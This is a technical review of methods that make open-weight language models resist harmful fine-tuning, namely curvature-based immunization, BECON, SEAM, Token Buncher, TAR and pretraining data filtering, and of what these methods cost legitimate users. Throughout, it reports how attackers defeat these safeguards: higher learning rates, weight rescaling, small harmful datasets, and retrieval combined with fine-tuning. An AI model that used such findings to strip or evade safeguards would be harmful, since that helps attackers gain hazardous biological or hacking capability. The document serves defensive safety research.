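Their theory covers a simplified attack called linear probing. The attacker keeps most of the model frozen, uses it to turn each input into a list of numbers, and trains only a final layer on those numbers. If the frozen part is a matrix F and the rows of X are a task's inputs, the curvature in every direction comes from one matrix:

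H = Fᵀ(XᵀX)F

The harmful and harmless tasks share F, but each has its own X. The developer therefore looks for an F that gives a large κ with the harmful inputs and a small κ with the harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if κ for the harmful task is much larger than on the raw inputs, κ for the harmless task is no larger than on the raw inputs, and performance on the harmless task stays competitive. These conditions correspond to resistance, trainability and stability, although the trainability condition covers only one harmless task.

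The algorithm repeats a short cycle. It trains the final layer on the harmless task for one step, calculates H for both tasks, and then adjusts F to reduce the sum of three quantities. One is the ordinary loss on the harmless task. The other two are penalties based on the singular values σ of each H:

R_well = ½ × (largest σ² − average σ²), for the harmless task

R_ill = 2 / (average σ² − smallest σ²), for the harmful task

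R_well is zero when the curvature is the same in every direction, so reducing it makes the harmless task easier to learn. R_ill shrinks as the harmful task's curvatures spread apart. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either penalty alone moves κ in the intended direction. They do not prove this for all three quantities together, so the developer has to balance them by trial and error.

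They tested the method on house-price records, handwritten digits and photographs. For the house data, predicting the sale price stood in for the harmful task and predicting the lot size for the harmless one. For the photographs, they used two existing image classifiers, ResNet18 and ViT. The harmless task was the general image recognition the classifiers already did, and the "harmful" one was identifying car models or the country where a photograph was taken. The table shows how many times larger κ became, so a number below 1 means the task became easier to learn.

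| Test | Change in κ, "harmful" task | Change in κ, harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, using only R_ill | × 90 | × 72 |
| House prices, full method | × 19 | × 0.05 |
| Handwritten digits | × 6.3 | × 0.15 |
| ResNet18, car models | × 2.4 | × 0.70 |
| ViT, car models | × 7.9 | × 0.32 |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 |
| ViT, countries | × 21 | × 0.70 |

In the first row, where the developer considers only the attacker, the harmful task became 90 times worse conditioned and the harmless one 72 times worse. Adding the other two terms reversed the effect on the harmless task but lost most of the effect on the harmful one. The full method also weakened an ability ResNet18 already had. In the car test, its accuracy on general image recognition fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while ViT's rose by about one point.

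These results show that selective protection is possible in principle, but the tests differ greatly from how a business would fine-tune a language model. The harmless task in each test was the one the developer had used to build the defence. A business may have a task the developer has never seen, and the algorithm does nothing to keep κ low for that task. The theory also assumes that the attacker trains only the final layer, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning change earlier layers.

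A large κ may not be enough to stop an attacker either. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a fine-tuning run can still make rapid progress if the harmful loss is steep near the released weights. Their method, BECON, also flattens that loss.

### When harmful and harmless tasks overlap

Zheng and colleagues find that the strength of their method depends on the angle between the main directions in the two tasks' data. If those directions line up perfectly, in the same order of importance, the method cannot make one task harder and the other easier.

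A model with two weights can illustrate what happens between no overlap and complete overlap. The numbers are invented for the purpose. Before any protection, the curvature is 1 in every direction. The harmful task mainly moves the weights in one direction, and the developer raises the curvature there to 10,000. The harmless task mainly moves the weights in a direction at an angle φ to the harmful one. The overlap between the two is cos²φ, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are the same. Along its main direction, the harmless task meets a curvature of

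C = 1 + 9,999 × cos²φ

Its largest safe learning rate is 2/C. Suppose the harmless task also requires learning in a direction at right angles to its main one, where the curvature is still 1. The last column gives the number of steps plain gradient descent needs to remove 99% of the error in that direction at a learning rate of 1/C.

| Angle between the tasks | Overlap | Curvature for the harmless task | Largest safe learning rate | Steps |
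|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 89.4° | 0.01% | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 84.3° | 1% | 101 | 0.02 | 463 |
| 71.6° | 10% | 1,001 | 0.002 | about 4,600 |
| 45° | 50% | 5,001 | 0.0004 | about 23,000 |
| 0° | 100% | 10,000 | 0.0002 | about 46,000 |

A 1% overlap between the harmful and harmless tasks cuts the largest safe learning rate to a hundredth of its original value. Most of the reduction happens while the tasks are still almost unrelated, because even a small share of a very large curvature is large. The figures would differ for a real model, where tasks involve many directions at once. Fine-tuners also usually use optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight separately, which can soften the effect.

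The developer could instead raise the curvature at right angles to the harmless task. This wouldn't affect the harmless user, but the defence would weaken as the two tasks overlap more. The harmful task would have a curvature of about 5,000 at 50% overlap, but only about 101 at 99%. The developer could restore the full 10,000 at 99% overlap by raising the added curvature to about a million. But if the real harmless task then lay about half a degree away from where the developer expected it, its curvature would be about 101 and its largest safe learning rate would again fall to a hundredth of its original value. A developer who publishes a model for thousands of unknown users cannot know their tasks that precisely.

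Selective safeguards should therefore have the most trouble sparing legitimate work closest to the restricted field. A group that designs vaccines trains its model on papers about how viruses enter cells and escape the immune system, and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would choose many of the same papers. The insurer's claims letters have little in common with those papers, so a selective safeguard could more easily spare the insurer's fine-tuning.

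Defensive security may be the hardest case. In Zheng and colleagues' simplified setting, H depends on the inputs and not on the answers the model should learn. If an engineer trained a model to repair a collection of flawed programs, and an intruder trained one to write attacks on the same programs, their tasks would have the same H, so any F that slowed the intruder would slow the engineer equally. The result is less clear-cut for language models, because their curvature also depends on the text they learn to write, but much of that text would be similar too.

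Zheng and colleagues did not measure this effect in biology or security. Their closest evidence is the digit experiment, in which they paired each digit, as the harmful task, with every other digit as the harmless one. The method worked for all 90 pairs, including look-alikes such as 4 and 9, which suggests that similar tasks can be separable. But the developer knew the harmless digit in advance, and the model did not have to learn a new one afterwards. TAR's garbled answers to elementary biology questions fit the prediction better, although they show lost knowledge rather than difficulty in training. A direct test would be to protect a language model against fine-tuning for software attacks, then count how many more training steps it needs to learn to repair the flaws those attacks exploit.

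## How well do protected models learn harmless tasks?

Models protected with recent safeguards learn simple tasks, such as sorting news articles, about as well as the original models do. They do slightly worse in mathematics. The evidence comes from a few small experiments, mostly on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. The experiments didn't cover specialized work such as medicine and security.

### TAR's economics test

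Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of their TAR models on economics texts, making two passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.000002. They then tested the models on MMLU's high-school economics questions and on the restricted part of WMDP.

| Restricted knowledge | Economics, before | Economics, after | Restricted questions, before | Restricted questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
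| Biological | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Chemical | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

Both models learned some economics, and both safeguards remained effective. But Tamirisa and colleagues did not fine-tune an unprotected model in the same way, so we can't tell from these figures how much TAR reduced learning. TAR blocked none of the learning if the original Llama would also have gained five points, but two thirds of it if Llama would have gained fifteen. The biology version had already lost over 12 points on MMLU, so some of its gain may be recovered knowledge rather than new learning.

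The test was also an easy one, because most of the attacks in the same paper used learning rates 10 or 20 times higher and economics has little to do with biological weapons. Tamirisa and colleagues mention that when TAR kept restricted knowledge hidden during an attack, the attacked model's general ability was also low afterward. They consider this acceptable because preserving that ability is up to the attacker. This effect is also why they warn against including forget-set material in harmless training data.

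### How BECON slows harmful training

The upper limit behind Zheng and colleagues' method doesn't rule out fast harmful training, so Nguyen and colleagues based BECON on a lower limit. For small learning rates it is roughly

remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × starting loss − (η/2) × S

"Loss" here is measured from the lowest value that training could reach. As before, κ is the condition number, t the number of steps and η the learning rate. S is a weighted sum of the squared slopes encountered during training.

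A large κ keeps the first term high. If κ is 1,000, that term is still 90% of the starting loss after 100 steps. But steep slopes make S large, and once the second term is as large as the first, the formula guarantees nothing. The developer therefore needs both a large κ and gentle slopes on harmful data. The proof assumes a single bowl and training on the whole dataset at every step, but real fine-tuning satisfies neither assumption.

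BECON starts from ordinary refusal training and adds two goals. To flatten the harmful loss L, it takes a small step of length ρ downhill on a batch of harmful examples and penalizes the improvement:

L(before the step) − L(after the step) ≈ ρ × slope

Calculating the loss's true curvature across billions of weights is impractical, so to raise κ, the method splits the batch into small groups and measures how steep the loss is for each one. It then makes the steepest group steeper and the shallowest group shallower. This partly counteracts the flattening, so the developer has to balance the two.

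Nguyen and colleagues tested each part by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, one fifth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. With refusal training alone, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious questions. Adding only the curvature goal lowered this to 20.1%, adding only the flattening goal to 10.4%, and adding both to 3.7%. When the harmless examples were film reviews or news articles, the curvature goal alone did nearly as well as both together.

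An attacker with the weights can train the model on harmful examples alone. The next table shows the percentage of malicious questions that got a harmful answer after such an attack on models protected by TAR, BECON or the noise-based safeguard RepNoise. The attack used LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
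| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

RepNoise's lead at 20 passes was probably luck. Over three runs with different random seeds, it averaged 32.3%, against 25.6% for BECON. Raising the learning rate tenfold also defeats BECON, increasing the harmful share after only five passes from 1.0% to 47.9%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, so a skilled individual who tries a few settings would succeed.

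### How SEAM turns harmful training against the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, take a different approach with SEAM, a self-destructing safeguard. Let a be the gradient of the harmful loss, which lists its slope for every weight, and let b be the gradient of the harmless loss. A small training step on harmful data changes the harmless loss by about

−η × (a · b)

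The product a · b is positive when the gradients for harmful training and general ability point in similar directions. Harmful training then improves the model's general ability, or at least does not damage it. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposite directions, which makes the product negative, so each step towards harmful behaviour reduces the model's general ability.

The formula treats the two kinds of data symmetrically, so a training step on harmless data raises the loss on harmful data, which doesn't matter to a legitimate fine-tuner. In principle, SEAM can therefore make harmful training damage the model without impairing harmless training, provided that the fine-tuner's data produce a gradient similar to that of the developer's harmless data. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset to represent harmless data and 4,000 harmful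 questions and answers to represent attacks.

SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and directly raises its loss on harmful examples, so that an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more along the way. In the main test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a protected Llama-2-7B for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. Its average score on four general tests fell from about 51% to 42.7% at a learning rate of 0.00005, and to 25.8% at 0.0001, where the model produced strings of disconnected words. The unprotected model stayed near 50% at both rates and became thoroughly harmful.

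### Scores after harmless fine-tuning

Both groups also fine-tuned protected and original versions of Llama-2-7B on the same three harmless tasks. All scores are percentages.

| Task | Original, BECON tests | BECON | Original, SEAM tests | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2: judge whether a film review is positive | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| AGNEWS: sort news into four categories | 84.1 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
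| GSM8K: solve school mathematics problems | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 17.3 |

The protected models match or beat the originals at sorting text. Both score about two points lower in mathematics, a loss of about 12% of the original's score with BECON and 8% with SEAM. Mathematics is the only one of the three tasks that requires several steps of written reasoning, and TAR also did its worst damage there. Because the differences are small and Nguyen and colleagues ran their open-weight experiments with a single random seed, chance may explain some of the loss. On a fourth task, following general instructions, SEAM raised the score from 40.4% to 43.7%.

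BECON's results also show that a safeguard can slow harmful training more than harmless training. The harmless runs used 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.00001. With the same settings, harmful training reached only about half of its eventual level.

Whether a protected model seems to do better or worse depends on which model it is compared with. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues compared BECON with a Llama-2-7B that had received only ordinary refusal training. After the same mathematics training, BECON scored 16.0%, almost four points above that model's 12.2% but about two points below the untouched model's 18.2%. The comparison with the untouched model is the one that matters to a company choosing a model to download, because the untouched model is usually available too.

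The comparison for Google's Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in these experiments, has the same problem. After fine-tuning on data that were one-fifth harmful, the model scored 58.1% in mathematics with BECON and 56.7% with refusal training alone. Nguyen and colleagues give no score for an untouched Gemma, which might have done better than either.

The SEAM scores may also be flattering because Wang and colleagues report results for harmless fine-tuning only on Llama-2-7B, the model that SEAM damaged less. Before any fine-tuning, SEAM lowered that model's average on the general tests by only 0.8 points, but it lowered the average of a newer Llama with eight billion weights by 6.3 points.

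### Can ordinary training data trigger the collapse?

A safeguard that destroys the model is riskier for a legitimate user than one that only slows training. Wang and colleagues tested this risk by fine-tuning the SEAM model on Alpaca, with and without harmful examples mixed in. The model averaged 51.5% on the general tests after training on Alpaca alone and 50.8% with 20% harmful examples, so it did not collapse in either case. On the contaminated data, the original model's harmfulness score rose from 5.0 to 76.6, while the protected model's reached only 9.5. This protection would benefit a company that trains on customer messages without reading them all.

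The test was easy, however. Wang and colleagues used the Alpaca dataset to build the safeguard, so Alpaca's gradient should be about as safe as any. They also ran the test at a learning rate of 0.00005, where even purely harmful data lowers the general score only to 42.7%. A more informative test would use data from an unrelated field and a learning rate of 0.0001, where the collapse is complete.

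In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, paired with helpful answers. The general score rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%, and the rate of mistaken refusals fell from 16% to 8%. This is encouraging for a clinic whose notes mention overdoses. But the experiment used LoRA, which rarely triggers the collapse. Even when Wang and colleagues used it with purely harmful data, the general score ended between 43.6% and 48.6%. People who train adapters therefore seem fairly safe from a sudden collapse, but there is less evidence about those who fine-tune every weight.

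Long runs may carry more risk. Even at a learning rate of 0.000001, which makes each step tiny, harmful training lowered the general score to 45.5% after 2,500 steps, 39.2% after 12,500 and 25.7% after 50,000. It is unclear whether a small share of harmful-looking text could cause similar damage over a long harmless run.

Once a model has collapsed, further training hardly helps. Wang and colleagues retrained one on 10,000 Alpaca examples for 50 passes, and its score went from 24.5% to 25.5%. A legitimate user can go back to the original download, so an accidental collapse wastes the computing for that run and the time spent working out what went wrong. Safety researchers who deliberately train on harmful examples would trigger the collapse whenever their training settings were strong enough.

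### Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

The experiments above show a model examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the better ones. It suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, such as code that must pass a set of tests. In one common version, the model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets a score:

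score = its own reward − average reward of the other answers

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If all the answers are nearly identical, they get the same reward, so every score is about zero and the model learns nothing.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defends against reinforcement learning attacks by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions on harmful questions. The model then keeps writing the same refusal, so an attacker has no varied answers to reward. (TAR instead raises entropy.) The method also adds noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Ordinary answers seldom use those tokens, but an attacker who forces the model away from its refusals makes it use them, and its answers become incoherent.

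The defence lowered harmfulness scores by 52.4% across three models and four reinforcement-learning algorithms. Feng and colleagues report that performance fell by 0.3% on ordinary tasks and by 0.3% on creative tasks, where a lack of variety would do the most damage. They also state that the protected models can still be trained for harmless purposes.

Legitimate users are at risk if the low entropy spreads beyond harmful questions. For example, a security team might ask the model to repair flawed code and get the same repair every time. Reinforcement learning would then stall, even though the model still scored well on ordinary tests. Before paying for a training run, the team can sample a dozen answers to its own questions from the protected and original models and compare how much they vary.

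### What a fair test would compare

Researchers measure how well protected models resist tampering much more thoroughly than how well they learn harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench tests harmless fine-tuning only as a way of damaging the safeguard. *TamperTest*, a 2026 framework, tracks safety and general ability throughout an adversarial fine-tuning run and combines the results into a single measure of tamper resistance. Legitimate fine-tuners need similar tracking for a harmless task, showing how quickly the protected model improves compared with the original.

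None of the existing tests on harmless tasks compares protected and unprotected models both before and after training. TAR's test has scores from before and after training but no unprotected model. The BECON and SEAM tests include an unprotected model but compare only scores after training. The lack of earlier scores matters most for the easiest tasks. A chat model can probably recognize a positive film review without any fine-tuning, so a score of 94% after training reveals little about whether the protected model can learn something new.

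Training settings can also affect performance more than the safeguard does. On the news task, the unprotected Llama-2-7B scored 84.1% in one group's experiments and 90.0% in the other's, a larger gap than any effect of protection in the table. A fair test would therefore require tuning the learning rate separately for each version of the model and repeating the final runs with several random seeds. Otherwise, a safeguard might seem to reduce performance only because it needs different settings, or seem harmless because the unprotected model was badly tuned.

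The test tasks should represent the legitimate fine-tuners whom a safeguard might hinder. Claims letters would represent work far from the restricted subject, while vaccine papers and software repair would represent work close to it. The harmless tests of TAR, BECON and SEAM included nothing similar to those two closer tasks. The developer should not have used any of the test tasks to build the safeguard.

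For each version, the tester would record the final score, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed target, the computing cost, and the share of runs that diverge or collapse. Failed runs are easy to leave out of a table of final scores, but the user pays for them. With a method like SpecDef, which blocks training on all data, they could be the whole result. If failures happen at random and each failed run costs as much as a successful one, the average cost of getting one usable model is

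cost = steps per run × cost per step ÷ share of runs that succeed

Suppose training the clinical scribe takes 940 steps on an unprotected model and never fails. A protected version reaches the same accuracy but needs 1,400 steps, and one run in four collapses. Each usable model then takes an average of 1,400 ÷ 0.75, or about 1,870 steps. The medical group would need about twice as many training steps, but a comparison of accuracy alone would show no difference.

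## Does filtering the training data cost legitimate users less?

For most users, it does. A model trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology scores about as well on general tests as an unfiltered one, and in a small test it responded similarly to harmless fine-tuning. The drawbacks mainly affect biology and medical groups, because the filter also removes a lot of ordinary medical material, which the model is slow to learn afterwards.

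### How the filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch to compare filtered and unfiltered data. Every training run used 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions.

The filter has two stages. The first approves any document that contains fewer than two of the 6,178 technical terms on a blocklist. A language model extracted these terms from papers that experts had linked to biological threats. About 92% of the web documents pass at this stage. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then checks the rest in chunks. It rejects a document if it estimates that any chunk has more than a 1.05% chance of being hazardous, so it discards many documents that it rates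 as almost certainly harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two settings. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist catches. It removed 8.4% of the web documents (about 35 million) and 9.4% of the documents in the final phase. The weak filter treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. The filtered models trained twice on some of the remaining data, so they got as much training as the unfiltered one.

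Using both stages throughout added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The larger drawback is that a developer has to filter before training starts, but can apply unlearning and TAR to a finished model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Each run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and a run for a leading model takes far more computing.

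### What general users lose

The table shows scores as percentages. The last two rows use stricter versions of WMDP's biology questions, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. One version leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

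| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: general knowledge | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA: everyday physical common sense | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA: predict the last word of a passage | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag: choose a plausible continuation | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |

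The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter barely lowered it, whereas TAR lowered it by ten points or more. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably not a real benefit, since the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on the same test in another of the paper's comparisons.

None of these tests requires the model to write more than a word, and similar tests failed to detect most of the damage that TAR did. There is less reason to suspect hidden damage here, because filtering the data leaves the training process itself unchanged, and nothing disrupts the model's weights afterwards. Still, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that discarding so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

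They also fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the same harmless data, about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions. They scored both models before and after this training, a full comparison that the tests of TAR, BECON and SEAM lacked.

| Test | No filter, before | No filter, after | Weak filter, before | Weak filter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.7 | 43.6 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
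| PIQA | 76.6 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| LAMBADA | 51.9 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 61.7 |
| HellaSwag | 55.2 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 55.7 |

The two models changed in similar ways. Both scored lower on MMLU, and the filtered model's score fell by one point more. O'Brien and colleagues ran the test to check whether the filtered model was failing WMDP because it was unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions, so the task was narrow. The results give no sign that filtering makes unrelated fine-tuning harder, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

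Filtering also protects these users from accidentally undoing a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text with the same settings as their attacks, and the models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. The same fine-tuning quickly weakened the protection on an unfiltered model that used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The insurer could therefore train a filtered model on claims letters without giving it hazardous knowledge, because the letters don't contain any.

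### What the filter takes from biologists

The blocklist covers much more than weapons terms. A random sample of 100 entries includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "memory b cells", "bioinformatics" and the HIV drug elvitegravir. In a labelled test that included web documents, 56% of the documents the blocklist flagged were false alarms. The share is probably higher on the web itself, where hazardous documents are rarer.

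Even the classifier made many mistakes. In the final phase, the weak filter discarded a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, and a report on why the body rejects transplanted lungs. It also discarded documents that had nothing to do with biology, such as an article on a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19, a news story on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. The insurer might notice such gaps if it handles claims for events cancelled in 2020.

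O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary biology with MMLU's high-school and college questions, and they describe the effect of filtering on their general tests as minor. But they left out MMLU's questions on virology and medical genetics, the subjects a vaccine developer would care about most, because those questions overlap with WMDP.

WMDP also covers useful knowledge. One of its six biology topics is viral vectors, the modified viruses that many gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. A gene-therapy company would see a model's low score as a defect, even though a developer worried about weapons would welcome it.

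More precise filters could reduce these losses. For one model, O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, which discarded only 0.94% of web documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone discards. They released this model but did not include it in their main tests, so it is unclear how much hazardous knowledge it has. It would be a good starting point for developing a filter that is acceptable to medical users.

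### Training the knowledge back in

A biology group could try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this as an attack by training their models on 24,453 scientific papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably lower on the WMDP benchmark than the unfiltered model, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which led the project. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training.

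The papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so a virology group would probably train on similar material. At these settings, the group would need more than 305 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model, whereas the clinical scribe's largest run used about 180 million. The same resistance that hinders an attacker would also make the model harder for a virologist to train.

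The virologist does have one advantage over many attackers, because a virology group already has the papers and people who can judge them. The training took only about 17 hours on two chips, so the computing needed would not stop many attackers, but O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of finding good data might. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. EleutherAI likewise hopes filtering will hold back attackers who lack data, but does not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good material.

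Rosati and colleagues compared the strongly filtered model with nine protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B, most of which used unlearning. They counted the training steps each model needed before it answered more than 60% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

| Model | Steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, unprotected | 20 | 10 |
| Llama, nine protected versions | 23 to 70 | 20 to 66 |
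| Strongly filtered model | 47.6% correct after 510 steps | 126 |

The filtered model lasted about twice as long as the best of the others at the higher rate and at least seven times as long at the lower one, even though it answered more questions correctly before training (40.8%, compared with 20% to 34% for most of the protected Llamas). But 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000. The two attacks had different goals and learning rates, and probably different training data, so a "10,000-step" safeguard may last that long only against the attack its developers chose.

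The comparison also pairs the filtered model with a stronger one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.4% on the full WMDP biology test, against 52.8% for the unfiltered version of O'Brien and colleagues' model. Rosati and colleagues note that even this unfiltered version learned nothing at learning rates below 0.00001, while Llama did learn at such rates. Some of the filtered model's resistance may therefore come from a base model that is hard to train. Testing this requires the unfiltered version, which Rosati and colleagues left out of their comparison.

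### Why removing information guarantees nothing

Rosati and colleagues made that comparison in a second paper, from October 2026. They trained the strongly filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps, using plain gradient descent, and repeated each run three times. They then tested the models on questions left out of training.

| Model | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
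|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after rescaling | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Filtering added only 25 steps. The last row shows the filtered model after the rescaling of attention weights described earlier. This rescaling requires no training or data, and after it the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. The opposite rescaling slowed the unfiltered model to 225 steps, so it withstood this attack longer than the filtered model did, even though it had seen all the hazardous documents.

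Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for such rescaling. Their results on new questions are less unfavorable to filtering, because the rescaled model still finished six points behind. With only three runs of each kind, that gap could be partly chance.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much performance a biology group would lose. After identical training, the unrescaled filtered model scored almost 15 points below its unfiltered counterpart on new questions. The two were about 13 points apart on the full test before training, so the training did little to close the gap. A group with a good engineer could also rescale the model and recover more than half of the difference.

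The paper's main result is a proof that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. It measures information by mutual information, which is zero when a model's output reveals nothing about the correct answer. One of its examples has a single weight, a:

output = a × x

The input x is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is x itself. The developer releases the model with a = 0. The output is then always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. The loss is

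½ × (a − 1)²

Its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes a to

0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The model now answers every question correctly. It learned so quickly because the input already contained everything it needed, and only the link to the output was missing. Similarly, a filtered language model that knows a lot of general biology may need to learn only a few connections to recover a hazardous skill.

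Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still slow an attack, but they argue that a developer can't guarantee a minimum number of training steps just by removing hazardous documents. The developer would also have to show that the model's weights aren't arranged in a way that makes relearning fast, and that an attacker can't rearrange them that way with little compute.

### Supplying the knowledge in a prompt

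A biology group can also put the relevant papers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the right abstract was in the prompt.

Retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt, is probably the cheapest remedy for a medical group, and many businesses already use it. The test made retrieval look easier than it is, because the model always got the abstract that contained the answer. A real search sometimes returns the wrong paper, and a model with little virology knowledge will be less likely to detect the error. Retrieval also helps less with work that draws on many papers, such as choosing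 which of several vaccine designs to test first.

Anyone with hazardous documents can use the same method. O'Brien and colleagues prevented this by adding circuit breaking to the filtered model, which then failed to answer the questions even when given the abstract. But biologists would lose the remedy too. The combined defense also failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts, so it would stop novices and honest biologists more reliably than it would stop a skilled attacker.

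The developer of a closed model has a better option. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. With open weights, the developer can't control which documents people give the model.

### Where filtering has not worked

Filtering seems to work on detailed knowledge found in a small share of documents, but it has done much less to prevent general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from another research group, each with 1.7 billion weights, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. They think this is because a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen but hardly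 any to be rude. Filtering therefore gives a company that mainly worries about offensive answers little in return for the lost data.

Casper and colleagues write that filtering has also failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was reportedly ineffective. The reasons are hard to determine because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online posts, that Anthropic has since used a different method and obtained results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien finds OpenAI's negative result hard to reconcile with these results.

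Model size may be part of the answer. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and had little training by current standards, and even the unfiltered one scored only 11 points above guessing when the WMDP options were hidden. Larger models learn more from each document and can sometimes piece together facts that no single document states. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. If they do, the developer would have to discard more medical and biological text to get the same protection, and legitimate users in those fields would lose more.

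Casper and colleagues also leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. In biology, the developer could at least start from papers that experts had labelled, but in software the same report often explains both how to exploit a flaw and how to fix it. A filter strict enough to keep a model from learning to break into systems would probably also remove much of what a security engineer wants the model to know. Fine-tuning on vulnerability reports to restore that knowledge would also teach the model how to break into systems.

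## Does stopping stronger attackers cost legitimate users more?

As developers strengthen some safeguards, legitimate users can do less with the model. In the one experiment that traced this, protection soon levelled off while users' losses kept growing. No outside test has confirmed that any safeguard stops a skilled individual or a well-funded team, so nobody knows how much users would lose to one that did.

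A safeguard's protection and its burden on legitimate users could be related in three ways, and the difference matters to a developer considering whether to defend only against weaker attackers. Users' ability to fine-tune the model may fall steadily as resistance rises, in which case aiming lower gives some of it back. There may instead be a sharp threshold, below which a safeguard does almost nothing and above which it blocks nearly all training, including harmless training. Aiming lower would then give up the protection altogether. Or a safeguard may greatly restrict users and still fail to stop the attackers it targets, in which case the developer loses little by dropping it.

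### What attackers pay

Casper and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most, and even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars.

The longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* cost more than that. It took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $68 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A safeguard that lasted twice as long would cost the attacker another $68, which a skilled individual with a modest cloud budget could easily afford.

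Attackers who only want to remove refusals don't need much data either. In a preliminary test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct with no added safeguard, Hossain and colleagues used 64 harmful examples to raise the model's harmfulness score to 0.93 out of 1. Such examples are much easier to get than good data on a hazardous science.

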